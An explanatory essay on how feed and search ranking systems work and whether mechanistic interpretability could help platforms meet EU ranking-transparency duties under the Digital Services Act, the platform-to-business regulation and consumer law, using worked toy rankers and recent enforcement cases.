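# Whether mechanistic explanations could satisfy legal transparency duties for ranking and recommendation

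## How are feeds and search results ranked, and what would explain a ranking?

Recommender systems decide which posts, products or pages a person sees on an online platform, and in what order. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, defines them as any fully or partly automated system for suggesting information or setting its order or prominence, including in the results of a search that the user started (quoted in Söderlund, Engström and colleagues, 2024, *Regulating high-reach AI*). The law requires platforms to disclose the "main parameters" of these systems, a legal term for the criteria that matter most in a ranking, and gives regulators and researchers separate ways to investigate further.

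Interpretability researchers have built tools for tracing how a trained AI model arrives at an output. It is not obvious that their findings could help a platform meet its legal duties, because the platform runs several programs in sequence to produce a ranking, and only some of them are trained models.

### One post's way to the screen

When a member opens a large social network's app, the platform has a fraction of a second to fill the screen and too many posts to evaluate each one closely, so it narrows them down in stages. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommenders, lists the usual three: candidate generation, which picks a small set out of billions of items; ranking, which scores that set with a model that needs more computation; and re-ranking, which adjusts the order for aims such as diversity, fairness and revenue.

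Candidate generation has to take little compute. *Weight Coding* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the "two-tower" model that Pinterest, the image-sharing service, uses for image search. One half of the model turns the user, the image on the screen and the context into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The other half does the same for every candidate image, and the images whose embeddings point in the most similar direction to the first go forward. Some platforms then add another fast filter. *Connected Content Retriever* (2026) reports that LinkedIn has a small pre-ranking model that scores tens of thousands of candidates per request and must do so within 120 milliseconds for 99% of requests. If our post drops out this early, the main ranking model never scores it, so even a perfect account of that model won't explain why the member did not see it.

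If the post survives, the main model estimates how the member would react to it. LinkedIn's feed model typically scores 512 candidates at once, as Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*. Its outputs include the chance of a "long dwell", meaning that the member stays on the post beyond a set time, and the chance of a like, comment or share. Pinterest's ranker makes 15 such predictions. The shopping site AliExpress uses three (a click, an addition to the cart and a purchase), according to Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *SORT*.

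Predictions alone do not produce an order, because a post may be likely to collect likes and unlikely to start a conversation. Somebody has to decide how much each reaction is worth. Instagram does this with what Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, call a value model. In its basic form it is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + w₃ × p₃ + …

Each p is a predicted reaction, and each w is a scoring weight, which the platform sets. The production version also multiplies some groups of terms. Changing a weight can reverse the order of two posts even when the predictions stay the same. In an invented example, post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, while post B has a 25% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10, A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.26, so A ranks first. If a reply counts only 5, A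 scores 0.20 and B scores 0.255, so B ranks first.

Instagram's engineers keep this weighted sum separate from the models whose outputs it combines. Because it is "a formula, not a learned function", they can add or remove a term within hours. An automated search on live traffic tunes the weights to improve a few headline metrics, so the only reason for a given weight may be that those metrics went up.

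Chen and colleagues also report that on Instagram, the predicted chance that a viewer will like a post has a rank correlation of 0.69 with that viewer's past rate of liking. Much of the prediction therefore reflects how often the viewer likes posts in general, which makes it hard to read as a reason for showing a particular post. To address this, Instagram keeps the raw prediction and adds a separately weighted term for how far the post exceeds a baseline, which can be the viewer's usual rate, the item's usual rate, or a statistic of the other candidates in the same request. If the baseline comes from the other candidates, a post's score depends partly on which other posts were in the pool.

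Filters run before and after scoring. On X, they remove posts that are too old, that the viewer has already seen or that carry an unsafe label, judging by the published code that Bekavac and Mayer (2026) of the University of St. Gallen examined. The platform then assembles the page, placing advertisements and other modules between the ranked posts. More ranking can happen at this stage. Instagram uses one value model for the top of a session and another for the bulk of the feed. *Learning to Comparison-Shop* (2025) explains that at Airbnb, the home-rental marketplace, a last stage re-orders a short list of homes to account for business constraints and objectives.

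Web search follows a similar plan. The US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a set of notes used as a trial exhibit in the antitrust litigation over Google Search, describes how Google ranks pages. Google computes more than 100 raw signals, groups them into top-level signals and combines those into one score per page. Programs called "twiddlers" then re-rank the results that the score selected.

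### From hand-built signals to transformers

For a long time people could in principle read a ranking rule, because people had written it. Google kept writing its rules by hand longer than most. In a second exhibit from the same litigation, the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Kim describes almost every search signal as "hand crafted": engineers look at the data, fit a curve and work out the threshold. They do this so that they know what to fix when something breaks. Both calls took place while the parties were disputing remedies that might have made Google share data, and Google had an interest in presenting its signals as painstaking work that rivals could easily copy. Kim's account of why engineers like readable signals is still plausible.

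Nayak's call describes a later signal, RankEmbed, which places queries and pages in the same embedding space and measures the distance between them. It is very fast and works well for common queries, but less well for rare ones. By early 2025, according to the call, Google was rethinking its whole search system to give language models a larger role. It had also found that it could break the output of one such model, DeepRank, into components that resembled the traditional signals, and that combining the two gave better results. Kim mentions a related system meant to make language-model signals more transparent, but knew few of its details. So at least one company has broken down a ranking model's output for engineering reasons rather than to meet a legal duty.

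Feeds and marketplaces have moved further from hand-designed features. Airbnb's older rankers relied on several hundred features, many of them statistics that engineers had designed, such as a guest's total bookings over some period. *JourneyFormer* (Zha, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the transformer that replaced them. A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. This one reads up to 280 events from a guest's history and needs fewer than a hundred features. It helps rank the tens of thousands of homes that a search typically retrieves from more than 8 million.

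LinkedIn made the same change and cut its features by about 80%. Its transformer reads up to 1,000 posts that the member has seen, along with what the member did about each. Hertel and colleagues still had to supply two kinds of signal by hand. One was the post's popularity, which the model cannot infer from a member's own history. Adding it raised the accuracy measure for long dwells by 2.5%. The other was how much the viewer had interacted with the post's author over longer periods. The transformer can infer part of this from the history, but accuracy still fell by 0.3% when the engineers removed the explicit counts. LinkedIn also tried a fine-tuned language model as its ranker, but it never beat the existing system online, partly because the strength of a tie between two people is hard to express in a text prompt.

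In a newer design called generative recommendation, a model receives the user's context and produces the identifiers of the items to show, instead of scoring a supplied list (*RecoGEM*, 2026). Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, tested such a model on 5% of its traffic for a week. The model matched the entire multi-stage system and now handles all requests in one business scenario, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). *TGR* (2026) describes a more gradual change, which replaced one stage at a time and kept the existing safety, de-duplication and business-rule filters. X has moved in the same direction, replacing manual features with a transformer in the code it released in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reports.

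Learned patterns are harder to disclose than hand-built features because nobody designed or named the patterns. An engineer who built a feature called "bookings in the past year" could copy that name into a public notice. But somebody has to find and name the patterns that a transformer picks up from 280 events before a platform can disclose them.

### Two senses of "parameter"

Lawyers and engineers both talk about parameters, and the shared word invites confusion. In the DSA, the main parameters are criteria that a platform can state in plain language, such as "whether you follow the author". In machine learning, parameters are the numbers inside a model that training sets. Pinterest's ranker has 1.37 billion of them. The AliExpress model has 85 million, plus about 20 billion in the tables that hold its embeddings. A platform that published all 20 billion would have told its users nothing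 about why they see what they see. To keep the two apart, the engineers' numbers will go by the name of learned weights here, and "parameter" will keep its legal sense. (Bekavac and Mayer document yet another use in X's code, where a parameter is a configuration switch whose live value can differ between experimental groups.)

Scoring weights belong to neither group. They are few, the platform controls them directly, and they come close to stating a policy, such as how many likes a reply is worth. But learned weights can also hold policy choices as well as predictions. At Pinterest, Hou and colleagues had an AI agent edit the learned weights of trained models directly, with engineers deciding what to deploy. In an offline test on the image-search retrieval model, changing a single coefficient raised the share of fresh images in the top ten from 2% to 70%. Making such a change is a decision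 about what people see, yet it alters neither the model's input signals nor its architecture.

### Four ways to explain the same score

A ranker small enough to check by hand makes it easier to compare explanations. It has two input signals: whether the viewer follows the author of a post, and whether the viewer has replied to that author before. LinkedIn's viewer-and-author counts are a real counterpart. The score is

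score = 0.10 + 0.10 × follows + 0.30 × (follows and has replied before)

where each condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. Among 1,000 imaginary viewers of one post, the results are these:

| The viewer … | Score | Number of viewers |
|---|---|---|
| neither follows nor has replied | 0.10 | 780 |
| follows only | 0.20 | 140 |
| has replied only | 0.10 | 10 |
| follows and has replied | 0.50 | 70 |

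An earlier reply is worth nothing here unless the viewer also follows the author.

The simplest explanation is a description in words: "We show you more from people you follow, especially if you have talked to them before." This is true of this ranker and anyone can understand it, but it would be equally true if the bonus for an earlier reply were 0.01.

Attribution assigns each input signal a share of the output. The output is 0.50 for a viewer with both signals and 0.10 for a viewer with neither, leaving a difference of 0.40 to divide. Following alone adds 0.10. The remaining 0.30 appears only when both signals are present, and the formula does not determine how to divide it between them. An analyst needs a further rule, and the best known is the Shapley value, from game theory.

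A mechanistic explanation describes the steps between input and output. Suppose the platform had trained a neural network that gave exactly the four scores in the table. The network might contain a part that detects the combination of follow and reply and adds 0.30. Or it might add 0.40 for every viewer who follows and then subtract 0.30 for followers who have never replied, which would produce the same scores. To find out which account is right, an analyst intervenes on the network, for instance by switching off the part that supposedly does the subtracting, and checks whether the output changes as the account predicts.

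In a behavioural test, the tester varies a system's inputs and records its outputs without examining its internal workings. Four trials would reveal every score the toy ranker can give, but no number of trials would distinguish the two networks just described. Testing a real feed is much harder, because there are far too many input combinations to try and an outsider cannot simply set "has replied before" to 1. Researchers instead open dummy accounts or collect what real users see. Bekavac and Mayer rightly object that such methods can show that a system behaves in a certain way but not why, though many people who need an explanation have no use for the "why" in their sense.

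### Who needs the explanation?

Users scrolling through a feed can do more with a short explanation and a setting to change than with a diagram of the ranking system's internals. The DSA provides for disclosure in plain language and, on very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU), an option that does not rely on profiling. Business users, such as hosts on Airbnb or sellers on AliExpress, depend on their ranking for income, so they want to know how to improve it and whether a competitor gets better treatment.

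Auditors and regulators have to judge whether the platform's description is true across millions of people and whether it leaves out anything important. Regulators can order a very large platform to explain the design and logic of its recommender system. Researchers can apply for non-public data to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content, and they need material that lets them make their own measurements and lets others repeat them. A court may be considering one claimant and one decision. It then needs evidence about that decision that the other side can contest, and an average over all users is of limited help.

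Söderlund and colleagues sort these relations into horizontal transparency towards users and vertical transparency towards oversight bodies, and they find that the DSA's main advances are in vertical transparency. One reason vertical transparency matters is that individual users cannot see large-scale effects. In the toy ranker, for example, a viewer could learn at most one row of the table. Only someone who can see the whole population has access to the right-hand column, which shows that 780 people in 1,000 have no tie to the author.

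That column matters because a platform would have to state in its terms and conditions which criterion is "most significant". There is a good case for following, which raises the score on its own and does so for 210 of the 1,000 viewers. There is also a good case for an earlier reply, which adds more to the score (0.30 against 0.10), although only 70 viewers ever receive that addition. Someone could also argue that the most significant criterion is the combination of the two signals. All three answers would be based on the same complete and correct formula.

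## What does the Digital Services Act require platforms to tell users?

Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms to explain to users how their recommender systems choose and order what appears on the screen. Platforms must set out the main parameters in their terms and conditions, "in plain and intelligible language", along with any options users have to modify or influence them. The article also specifies what the main parameters must include and where platforms must put the controls.

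Under the Act, an online platform is a service that stores what its users supply and spreads it to the public, such as a social network or marketplace. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) point out in *The EU Digital Services Act* that micro and small enterprises, which have fewer than 50 staff and a low turnover, are exempt from Article 27. Search engines also seem to fall outside it. The law firm Freshfields reads it that way, and Article 3 supports this reading because it defines a recommender system as one "used by an online platform". Article 27 therefore would not oblige Google to list the main parameters of its web search. Article 5 of the EU's platform-to-business regulation sets separate ranking rules for business users, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the regulation exists purely to protect them.

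The definition is otherwise broad and does not single out the trained model. Candidate generation, filters, scoring weights and re-ranking all help determine the order, so a platform that described only its main model would cover only part of what the law defines as its recommender system.

### Criteria and reasons

Article 27(2) requires the main parameters to "explain why certain information is suggested to the recipient of the service". They must include at least the criteria that are "most significant" in determining what the user sees, and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters". According to Recital 70, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the law, the aim is for users to understand how the platform prioritises information for them, including when it does so based on profiling and their online behaviour.

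A list that only names input signals, such as "location" and "watch history", would not meet this wording, because a reader could not tell whether watching many cookery videos leads the platform to recommend more of them or to try something new. To explain why a post appears, the platform also has to say whether each criterion makes a post more or less likely to appear.

It is less clear how much a platform must say about how strongly each parameter counts. Freshfields reads Article 27 as requiring neither a full list of parameters nor the weight of each one, and the drafting history supports this reading. *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems* (2021) described a version, then under negotiation, that would have made platforms disclose the objective of the optimisation and the relative weight of each parameter. The final article mentions neither. Still, a platform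 cannot give reasons for the relative importance of two criteria without revealing which matters more, so it presumably has to disclose at least a rough order.

The duty to give reasons may be the most demanding part of the article. If a platform's managers decided to count one reply as ten likes because they want conversations, they can write that down. At Instagram, though, an automated search tunes the weights, so the truthful reason may be only that a few headline metrics went up. To give that reason, the company would have to name the metrics, and so disclose the objective that was dropped from the draft.

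Engineers can explain less about why a signal matters when its importance arises inside a trained model. They can write that the signal helped the model predict what people watch, but this is true of every signal the model relies on. A mechanistic explanation could show what the model uses the signal for. The platform could not publish that explanation as it stood, because a diagram of a transformer's internal parts is not plain and intelligible language. It would have to use the explanation as evidence for a sentence that a lay reader can follow.

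### Most significant by what measure?

In *Beyond the Checkbox*, an analysis of early DSA audit reports, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) note that the phrases "most significant" and "plain and intelligible language" remain undefined, so platforms and auditors set their own benchmarks. Whether a platform is found to comply can therefore depend on the benchmark chosen.

The toy ranker with two input signals shows how. One natural measure of significance is how far a viewer's score would fall without the signal. For a viewer with both signals, losing the earlier reply costs 0.30 and losing the follow costs 0.40, because the bonus for the reply disappears too. The average fall depends on whom the analyst counts:

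| Average fall in score without the signal | Follows the author | Has replied before |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 viewers | 0.042 | 0.021 |
| Only viewers who have the signal | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| A viewer with both signals | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| A viewer who only follows | 0.10 | 0 |

Across all viewers, following the author matters twice as much as having replied to them before. When each signal is measured only among the viewers who have it (210 follow the author and 80 have replied), the reply matters more. Both calculations are correct, and Article 27 gives no basis for choosing between them. Neither criterion explains much for the 780 viewers with no tie to the author. Any of them who see the post do so because of the flat 0.10 that everyone gets and because too few other posts scored higher.

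Platforms also decide how finely to divide their criteria. If a company groups likes, replies, follows and viewing time as "your activity", that group will outrank nearly everything else. If it splits them into forty separate signals, each may look minor, and the viewer's country could rank first. The broad label is safer to publish because it is almost certain to be right and commits the company to very little.

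### One account for all users

Platforms publish the explanation required by Article 27(2) in their terms and conditions, which are the same for all users and so cannot explain why one user saw a particular post at a particular time. This weighs against reading the article's singular phrase "the recipient of the service" as requiring a personal explanation.

Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius also read Article 27 as requiring platforms to explain how the system works in general. They contrast it with Article 26, on advertising, which requires platforms to give each person "meaningful information" about the main parameters behind each advertisement, easily accessible from the advertisement. Even this stricter rule does not specify the level of detail. If an advertiser targets men under 30, it is unclear whether the platform may say only that the audience was chosen by age and gender or must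 name the group. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the word "meaningful" favours naming it. When one of them looked up the reasons for some advertisements in November 2024, Facebook listed specific facts, including a minimum age of 25 and an earlier interest in video games. LinkedIn mentioned factors such as the growth rate of the user's employer but did not explain how they counted.

The lawmakers therefore knew how to require an explanation for each item, but they did so only for advertisements. For ordinary posts, a general account is enough. A platform that could explain every recommendation would still have to aggregate those explanations to write its notice, and the table above shows how much the notice depends on how it aggregates them.

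### Options to change the feed

Where a platform offers several options for ordering information, Article 27(3) requires a control that lets users select and change their preferred option at any time, directly accessible from the part of the interface where the ranking appears. But Article 27 does not require platforms to offer more than one option. In *Navigating the Digital Services Act*, a 2024 workshop paper, Reviglio and Fabbri doubt that smaller platforms will voluntarily take on the extra burden.

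Article 38 requires very large platforms to provide at least one option without profiling for each recommender system. In data protection law, profiling means the automated use of personal data to assess things such as someone's interests or behaviour. The final text, which Prighter's *Recommender systems* reproduces, extends this duty to the largest search engines.

A feed without profiling still ranks posts, so it still has main parameters, such as how recent or popular a post is. Solarova and colleagues doubt that auditors can tell whether such a mode eliminates profiling or merely gives the system less data while it targets people by other means. Engineers can answer part of this question without examining the model itself, by checking which data reach it.

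### What platforms have published

By the time Reviglio and Fabbri were writing, Instagram and TikTok had both published explanations of the parameters behind their recommendations. Instagram published a set of "recommender systems cards" that cover surfaces such as Reels, Stories and Explore separately. The cards describe the signals in enough detail for users to work out how their behaviour could change what they see. TikTok put its explanation in its Help Centre, and the two companies gave different amounts of detail.

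Both companies had made a serious attempt to name criteria under Article 27(2). But neither put the explanation in its terms and conditions. The terms only link to it, which Reviglio and Fabbri think may breach Article 27(1). A platform could reply that the DSA defines terms and conditions as all clauses that govern its contract with users, "irrespective of their name or form", and that a linked page can contain such clauses. However, a description of ranking signals does not seem to govern anything. The location matters in practice because a company can rewrite a help page more quietly than a contract.

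On both services, users could filter out chosen words or hashtags and switch to a feed without personalisation, but they could not adjust the parameters that the companies described. Reviglio and Fabbri conclude that the platforms had met the duty to explain but disregarded Article 27(3). The second conclusion seems too strict, because Article 27(3) requires a control only for the options that a platform offers. Finer control is technically possible, though. On Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, users can select or deselect the interests that the platform has inferred, such as "travel", and set how much each one counts.

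### Enforcement so far

Regulators have been more specific about whether users can switch feeds than about how platforms must describe them. The European Commission opened proceedings against the marketplace AliExpress in March 2024, and in June 2025 it made a series of the company's commitments binding for five years. Two of them concern recommender systems, according to *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025). AliExpress will give users, registered or not, a user-friendly way to make choices about personalisation for each recommender system. Its terms, its Transparency Centre and its search results page will also carry "easily accessible information, in plain language" on how it recommends products.

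The last two locations go further than Article 27(1), but the published version gives no criteria, order of importance or reasons. Wang and colleagues' paper on the company's ranking model contains more detail. Chapman (2025), in *Lessons From AliExpress' Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*, objects that the promise about personalisation sets no measurable goal, and argues that AliExpress should disclose its input data and weights. Chapman also notes that it is unclear from the announcement whether the company made more detailed commitments in confidence. Any breach of the promises counts as a breach of the DSA, and an independent trustee reports to the Commission on how AliExpress carries them out. But a company could keep a promise of plain-language information while describing its ranking in very little detail.

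In February 2026 the European Commission opened formal proceedings against Shein, another shopping platform, over illegal products, addictive design and the transparency of its recommender systems. The Commission's *Commission launches investigation into Shein under the Digital Services Act* (2026) restates the two duties, to disclose the main parameters of recommender systems and to offer an option without profiling. It does not specify how Shein's disclosures may have fallen short, and opening proceedings does not establish that they did.

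The Irish regulator, which supervises many platforms with European headquarters in Dublin, has focused on the choice of feed. Coimisiún na Meán's *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026) describes inquiries, under way since 5 May, into whether users of either service can directly and easily select a feed not based on profiling, as Article 27(3) requires, and whether the interfaces manipulate people away from that choice, which Article 25 forbids. A fine could reach 6% of turnover. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) invoked Articles 27(3) and 38 in a complaint against YouTube, and a lawsuit against Meta in the Netherlands also concerned the choice of feed. Each of these cases could succeed without anyone establishing how the profiled feed works.

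When the Commission has investigated how rankings affect people, it has relied mainly on other duties. It fined Temu €200 million in a case about illegal goods. Temu will examine whether its recommender systems help spread such goods, under a plan the Commission accepted in October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). The Commission's July 2026 case against Instagram and Facebook concerned addictive design, including personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026).

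In November 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the DSA by drawing users into "rabbit holes". Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the press release, in which the Commission explains that the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends. That explanation could truthfully appear in an Article 27 notice. The Commission objects to the rule's effect on someone who keeps watching videos about sadness or weight loss, and it bases its findings on the duties to assess and reduce risks.

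None of these cases provides an authoritative interpretation of Article 27(1) or (2). The AliExpress promises became binding without a public definition of "main parameters", the Shein announcement only opened a case, and the Irish investigations concern paragraph 3. Platforms therefore have little guidance beyond the text itself on what counts as a sufficient description.

### Complying without opening the model

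Under the Act's present wording, a platform can very probably write an acceptable notice without knowing how its model works internally. Its engineers know which input signals they supply, which reactions the model predicts and how the scoring weights combine the predictions. They can find out which signals matter most by removing one and measuring what changes, as LinkedIn's engineers did with the counts of past interactions between viewer and author. A product team could explain the results in two paragraphs of plain language.

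For the toy ranker, the platform would only have to add a reason to the plain-language sentence about following and talking, such as "because people enjoy hearing from those they talk to". A reader couldn't tell from the formula whether that reason is true.

A false notice is easier to detect when it is specific. Solarova and colleagues recount a study of the short explanations that TikTok attached to individual videos. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. The researchers could tell that this was false because they controlled the accounts and knew their history. If TikTok had instead written in its terms that it takes users' comments into account, the same experiment could not have shown the statement to be false, because it would be true if comments affected recommendations for even one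 user. TikTok's explanations had disappeared by the time Solarova and colleagues wrote their paper, so nobody can repeat the test.

Outsiders can sometimes detect that a platform has left out a criterion if the criterion is visible to them. *Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2021 study that found Amazon's recommender systems favoured the company's own brands over comparable products from other sellers, and anyone can see a product's brand on the page. It also refers to early DSA audits that found significant gaps between the criteria platforms document and what outside researchers can observe. Learned patterns are harder to detect. Suppose a model learned to detect tiredness from how a viewer scrolls, and ranked more sensational posts higher as a result. The platform could truthfully list "how you interact with content" among its main parameters, and neither users nor researchers would know what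 to look for. The engineers might not know either, so the omission need not be dishonest.

It would be even harder to prove that a platform had listed factors in the wrong order of importance. In the toy ranker, a platform could list either the earlier reply or the follow first and cite a row of the table to defend its choice. Until a regulator or court decides how to measure importance, such a notice can mislead people without being provably false.

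Very large platforms run some risk if their own data contradict their notices, because they face annual audits and regulators can order them to explain their systems. Smaller platforms must give users the same description under Article 27, but they are not subject to those audits or orders.

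## What do the platform-to-business rules require platforms to tell sellers?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), usually called the platform-to-business or P2B regulation, gave businesses that sell through online platforms a right to an explanation of ranking three years before the DSA gave one to ordinary users. It covers search engines and "online intermediation services", such as marketplaces, app stores and social networks where businesses offer goods or services to consumers. The regulation exempts small companies from some duties, such as running a complaints system, but not from Article 5, on ranking. A marketplace too small for Article 27 of the DSA therefore still has to explain its ranking to its sellers.

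### Marketplaces and search engines

Article 5(1) requires a marketplace to name the main parameters of its ranking in its terms and conditions and explain why they matter more than others. A search engine has no contract with most of the websites it ranks, so Article 5(2) requires it to publish a description that anyone can read without logging in, and to keep it up to date. The description must state the relative importance of the main parameters, but Article 5(2) does not mention reasons.

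Search engines must describe the parameters that are most significant "individually or collectively". In the toy ranker, an earlier reply counts only if the viewer also follows the author, and this wording would let a provider name that combination as one parameter. Recital 24 also defines a main parameter broadly, as any general criteria, processes, specific signals or "other adjustment or demotion mechanisms". A filter or a late re-ranking step can therefore qualify even if it is separate from the trained model.

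Unlike Article 27 of the DSA, Article 5(5) requires the description to give businesses "an adequate understanding" of whether, how and to what extent the ranking takes account of the characteristics of their goods and services and the relevance of those characteristics to consumers. For search engines, the description must also cover the design of websites, such as whether a page works well on a phone. The lawmakers wanted sellers to be able to improve their offers and compare ranking practices across platforms.

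### What a platform may withhold

Article 5(6) does not require platforms to disclose algorithms. They also do not have to reveal information that would, "with reasonable certainty", enable someone to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. The article does not affect the EU's trade secrets directive.

Under Recital 27, a company's commercial interests can never justify refusing to disclose the main parameters, and the company should at least base its description on "actual data" about how relevant each parameter is. A recital creates no duty by itself, but a company would struggle to defend a description its product managers wrote from memory if its own measurements contradicted it.

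The European Commission's *Guidelines on ranking transparency pursuant to Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2020) apply these limits to specific reasons for refusing disclosure. A provider cannot refuse merely because it has never revealed its parameters before or because the information is commercially sensitive. If fraud filters are a main parameter, the provider may keep the details secret but should disclose that the filters exist and explain in general terms how they can affect ranking.

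### The Commission's method for finding the main parameters

The guidelines are not binding, but they are the closest thing to an official method. The Court of Justice makes the final decision on what Article 5 means. The European Commission suggests that a provider start with what drove the algorithm's design, such as a wish to show goods that are local, cheap or of high quality. The provider can also consider what type of result it thinks is best and what would satisfy consumers most.

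A provider with a long list of parameters could then sort them into broad categories, work backwards to eliminate those with only a peripheral role, and divide the rest into subcategories. The Commission also recommends looking for unexpected factors, including those a seller would assume are irrelevant because they are unrelated to product quality. The examples in its annex include price, reviews, stock depth, the commission a seller pays and, for hotels, how punctually they pay their invoices. As a best practice, the provider would outline for sellers how it arrived at its list.

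A team could do most of this by discussing the design documents, and for a handwritten ranking rule they would probably get the right answer. But a trained model may rely on something its designers never intended, and the Commission's advice about design does not guard against that. Elsewhere in the guidelines, however, the Commission requires the list to be "a true reflection of what determines ranking". If the design documents name quality but measurements point to past sales, both this requirement and the recital's reference to "actual data" favour the measurements, though the guidelines do not explain how to make them.

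Attribution could help with the elimination step. Engineers would calculate a score for each input signal across many searches and drop the signals that hardly matter. They could also remove signals one at a time and record what changes, as LinkedIn did. Either way, they would have to decide how to group and count signals, the same choices that make "most significant" ambiguous in the DSA. The Commission recommends grouping but doesn't say how.

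Sellers also want to know what will happen if they change something, and an explanation of the model alone cannot tell them. Suppose a ranking model receives the share of visitors who buy a product, but not the product's price. Attribution would assign none of the score to price, and a mechanistic explanation would include no part of the network that processes it. Yet a seller who cuts the price may attract more buyers and rank higher a few weeks later. A useful description for sellers would therefore mention price, and the evidence for it would have to come from customer behaviour.

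Mechanistic findings seem more promising for the unexpected elements. A model might learn to favour listings photographed against a white background. Attribution to input signals would identify only "the image", which is of little use to a seller. An analyst who isolated the learned feature, switched it off and saw those listings fall would have found something sellers could act on. The Commission also advises that a description should be clear enough for businesses to see when an obvious factor plays no part, such as food labels on a health-food marketplace. The same approach could help here, since engineers can check that nobody feeds the labels to the model, but it is harder to establish that the model does not infer them from the product descriptions.

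### Machine learning as a "parameter"

The European Commission says a provider cannot just state that algorithms using artificial intelligence determine the ranking. The rest of its advice on machine-learned rankings is less helpful. Providers must decide whether machine learning is itself a main parameter. If it is, they could explain how large its impact is, whether it affects all the main parameters equally, and how often it may change them.

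This makes sense for a rule that people wrote and a learning system adjusts, but much less for Airbnb's transformer, which reads a guest's history and helps rank the homes directly. Calling machine learning one of the parameters there confuses the process that produces the ranking with the factors that go into it. Sellers would learn more from an account of which criteria the model has learned and how stable they are when the company retrains it.

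Retraining can also make a platform's description out of date. According to the guidelines, gradual changes that result from "a degree of deep-learning" require a new description once they alter the main parameters. Because a marketplace's description is part of its terms and conditions, the company must give sellers at least 15 days' notice of such a change, and more if they need longer to adapt. Taken literally, this means testing each new model before release and delaying it if the main parameters have changed. Engineers could automate an attribution test and run it on every version, but a mechanistic analysis that took a researcher weeks would be too slow to repeat each time.

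The Commission also advises providers to consider how often they run experiments, how large the test audience is and what effect the experiments have. A live test that is not properly isolated can change the ranking of offers from sellers who are not part of it.

### Too little and too much detail

The European Commission expects platforms to provide at least a "second layer" of explanation beyond a list of parameters. For example, if "quality" is a main parameter, the provider should consider explaining what quality consists of and, if it is based on a score, what goes into the score. "Search history" may also be too vague, especially if the provider knows that only certain parts of the history affect ranking.

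A provider can also give sellers too much information. The guidelines describe a marketplace that personalises its ranking by assigning up to 10,000 predefined features to consumers. Privacy settings can make this personalisation less effective, and the ranking may then give more weight to other factors, such as payments from sellers. The Commission thinks the marketplace may need to explain this to sellers, but without listing thousands of features. It also suggests indicating how much rankings differ between consumers. The description can be more technical than one for shoppers because sellers are professionals, and a provider could test it on a panel of sellers.

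These standards leave room for mechanistic evidence, since the second layer concerns what a broad label contains. An analysis might show, for example, that "search history" in a particular model mostly means the price range of the last few products viewed. But the advice about search history also gives companies a reason not to study their models, because a provider that knows which parts count has to be more specific. The "actual data" recital only partly corrects this, because a company can measure how much the whole search history matters without finding out what the model takes from it.

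The Commission is more flexible about where the description appears, and accepts Q&A pages, tutorials and videos as long as the information remains consistent and easy to find. The DSA defines terms and conditions in similar words to the platform-to-business rules, which gives some support to platforms that put their Article 27 explanations on linked help pages.

### Paying for a better position

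If the main ranking parameters include whether sellers pay for influence, Article 5(3) requires the platform to describe the payment options and their effects on ranking. Payment includes indirect remuneration, such as agreeing to use the platform's own delivery service. The European Commission suggests that platforms combine a written explanation with a simulator that shows how a payment would affect ranking.

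Indirect payment raises a question about how the ranking works inside. Sellers who use a marketplace's warehouse may rank higher because they deliver faster, or because the system rewards them for using the warehouse. The guidelines say that the extra duties on paid ranking may apply where the effect comes from "mere participation". In an invented example, 90% of the sellers who use the warehouse deliver fast, against 30% of the others. Two different rankers could then produce the same average lead:

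| | Added for fast delivery | Added for using the warehouse | Average lead of warehouse sellers | Lead over an equally fast seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker A | 0.20 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Ranker B | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The whole lead comes from delivery speed in ranker A, while half of it is a reward for using the warehouse in ranker B. An outsider who saw only the two groups' average positions could not tell the rankers apart. The platform's engineers could easily do so by changing one offer's warehouse entry without changing its delivery speed, then recording the score.

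That test fails if the model has no warehouse entry and infers warehouse use from, say, the return address. An analyst could instead look for a learned feature that represents warehouse use, switch it off and check whether equally fast sellers then received equal scores. This is probably the best use for a mechanistic explanation under the P2B rules, because the legal answer depends on how a seller's choice affects the score. A careful statistical comparison of equally fast sellers would often be good enough, though.

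### Related duties in consumer and competition law

Directive 2019/2161 gave shoppers a similar right. A site that lets consumers search for products from different sellers must provide general information on the main parameters of the ranking and their relative importance, in a place shoppers can reach directly from the results. Omitting this information can be an unfair commercial practice. The directive exempts search engines from the duty to provide it, and does not require sites to give reasons for the parameters' relative importance. It separately bans traders from concealing that someone paid for a higher place in search results.

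According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 that would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which now contains these rules, and re-enact its substance as a regulation. The duty to explain rankings would presumably carry over, but Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions.

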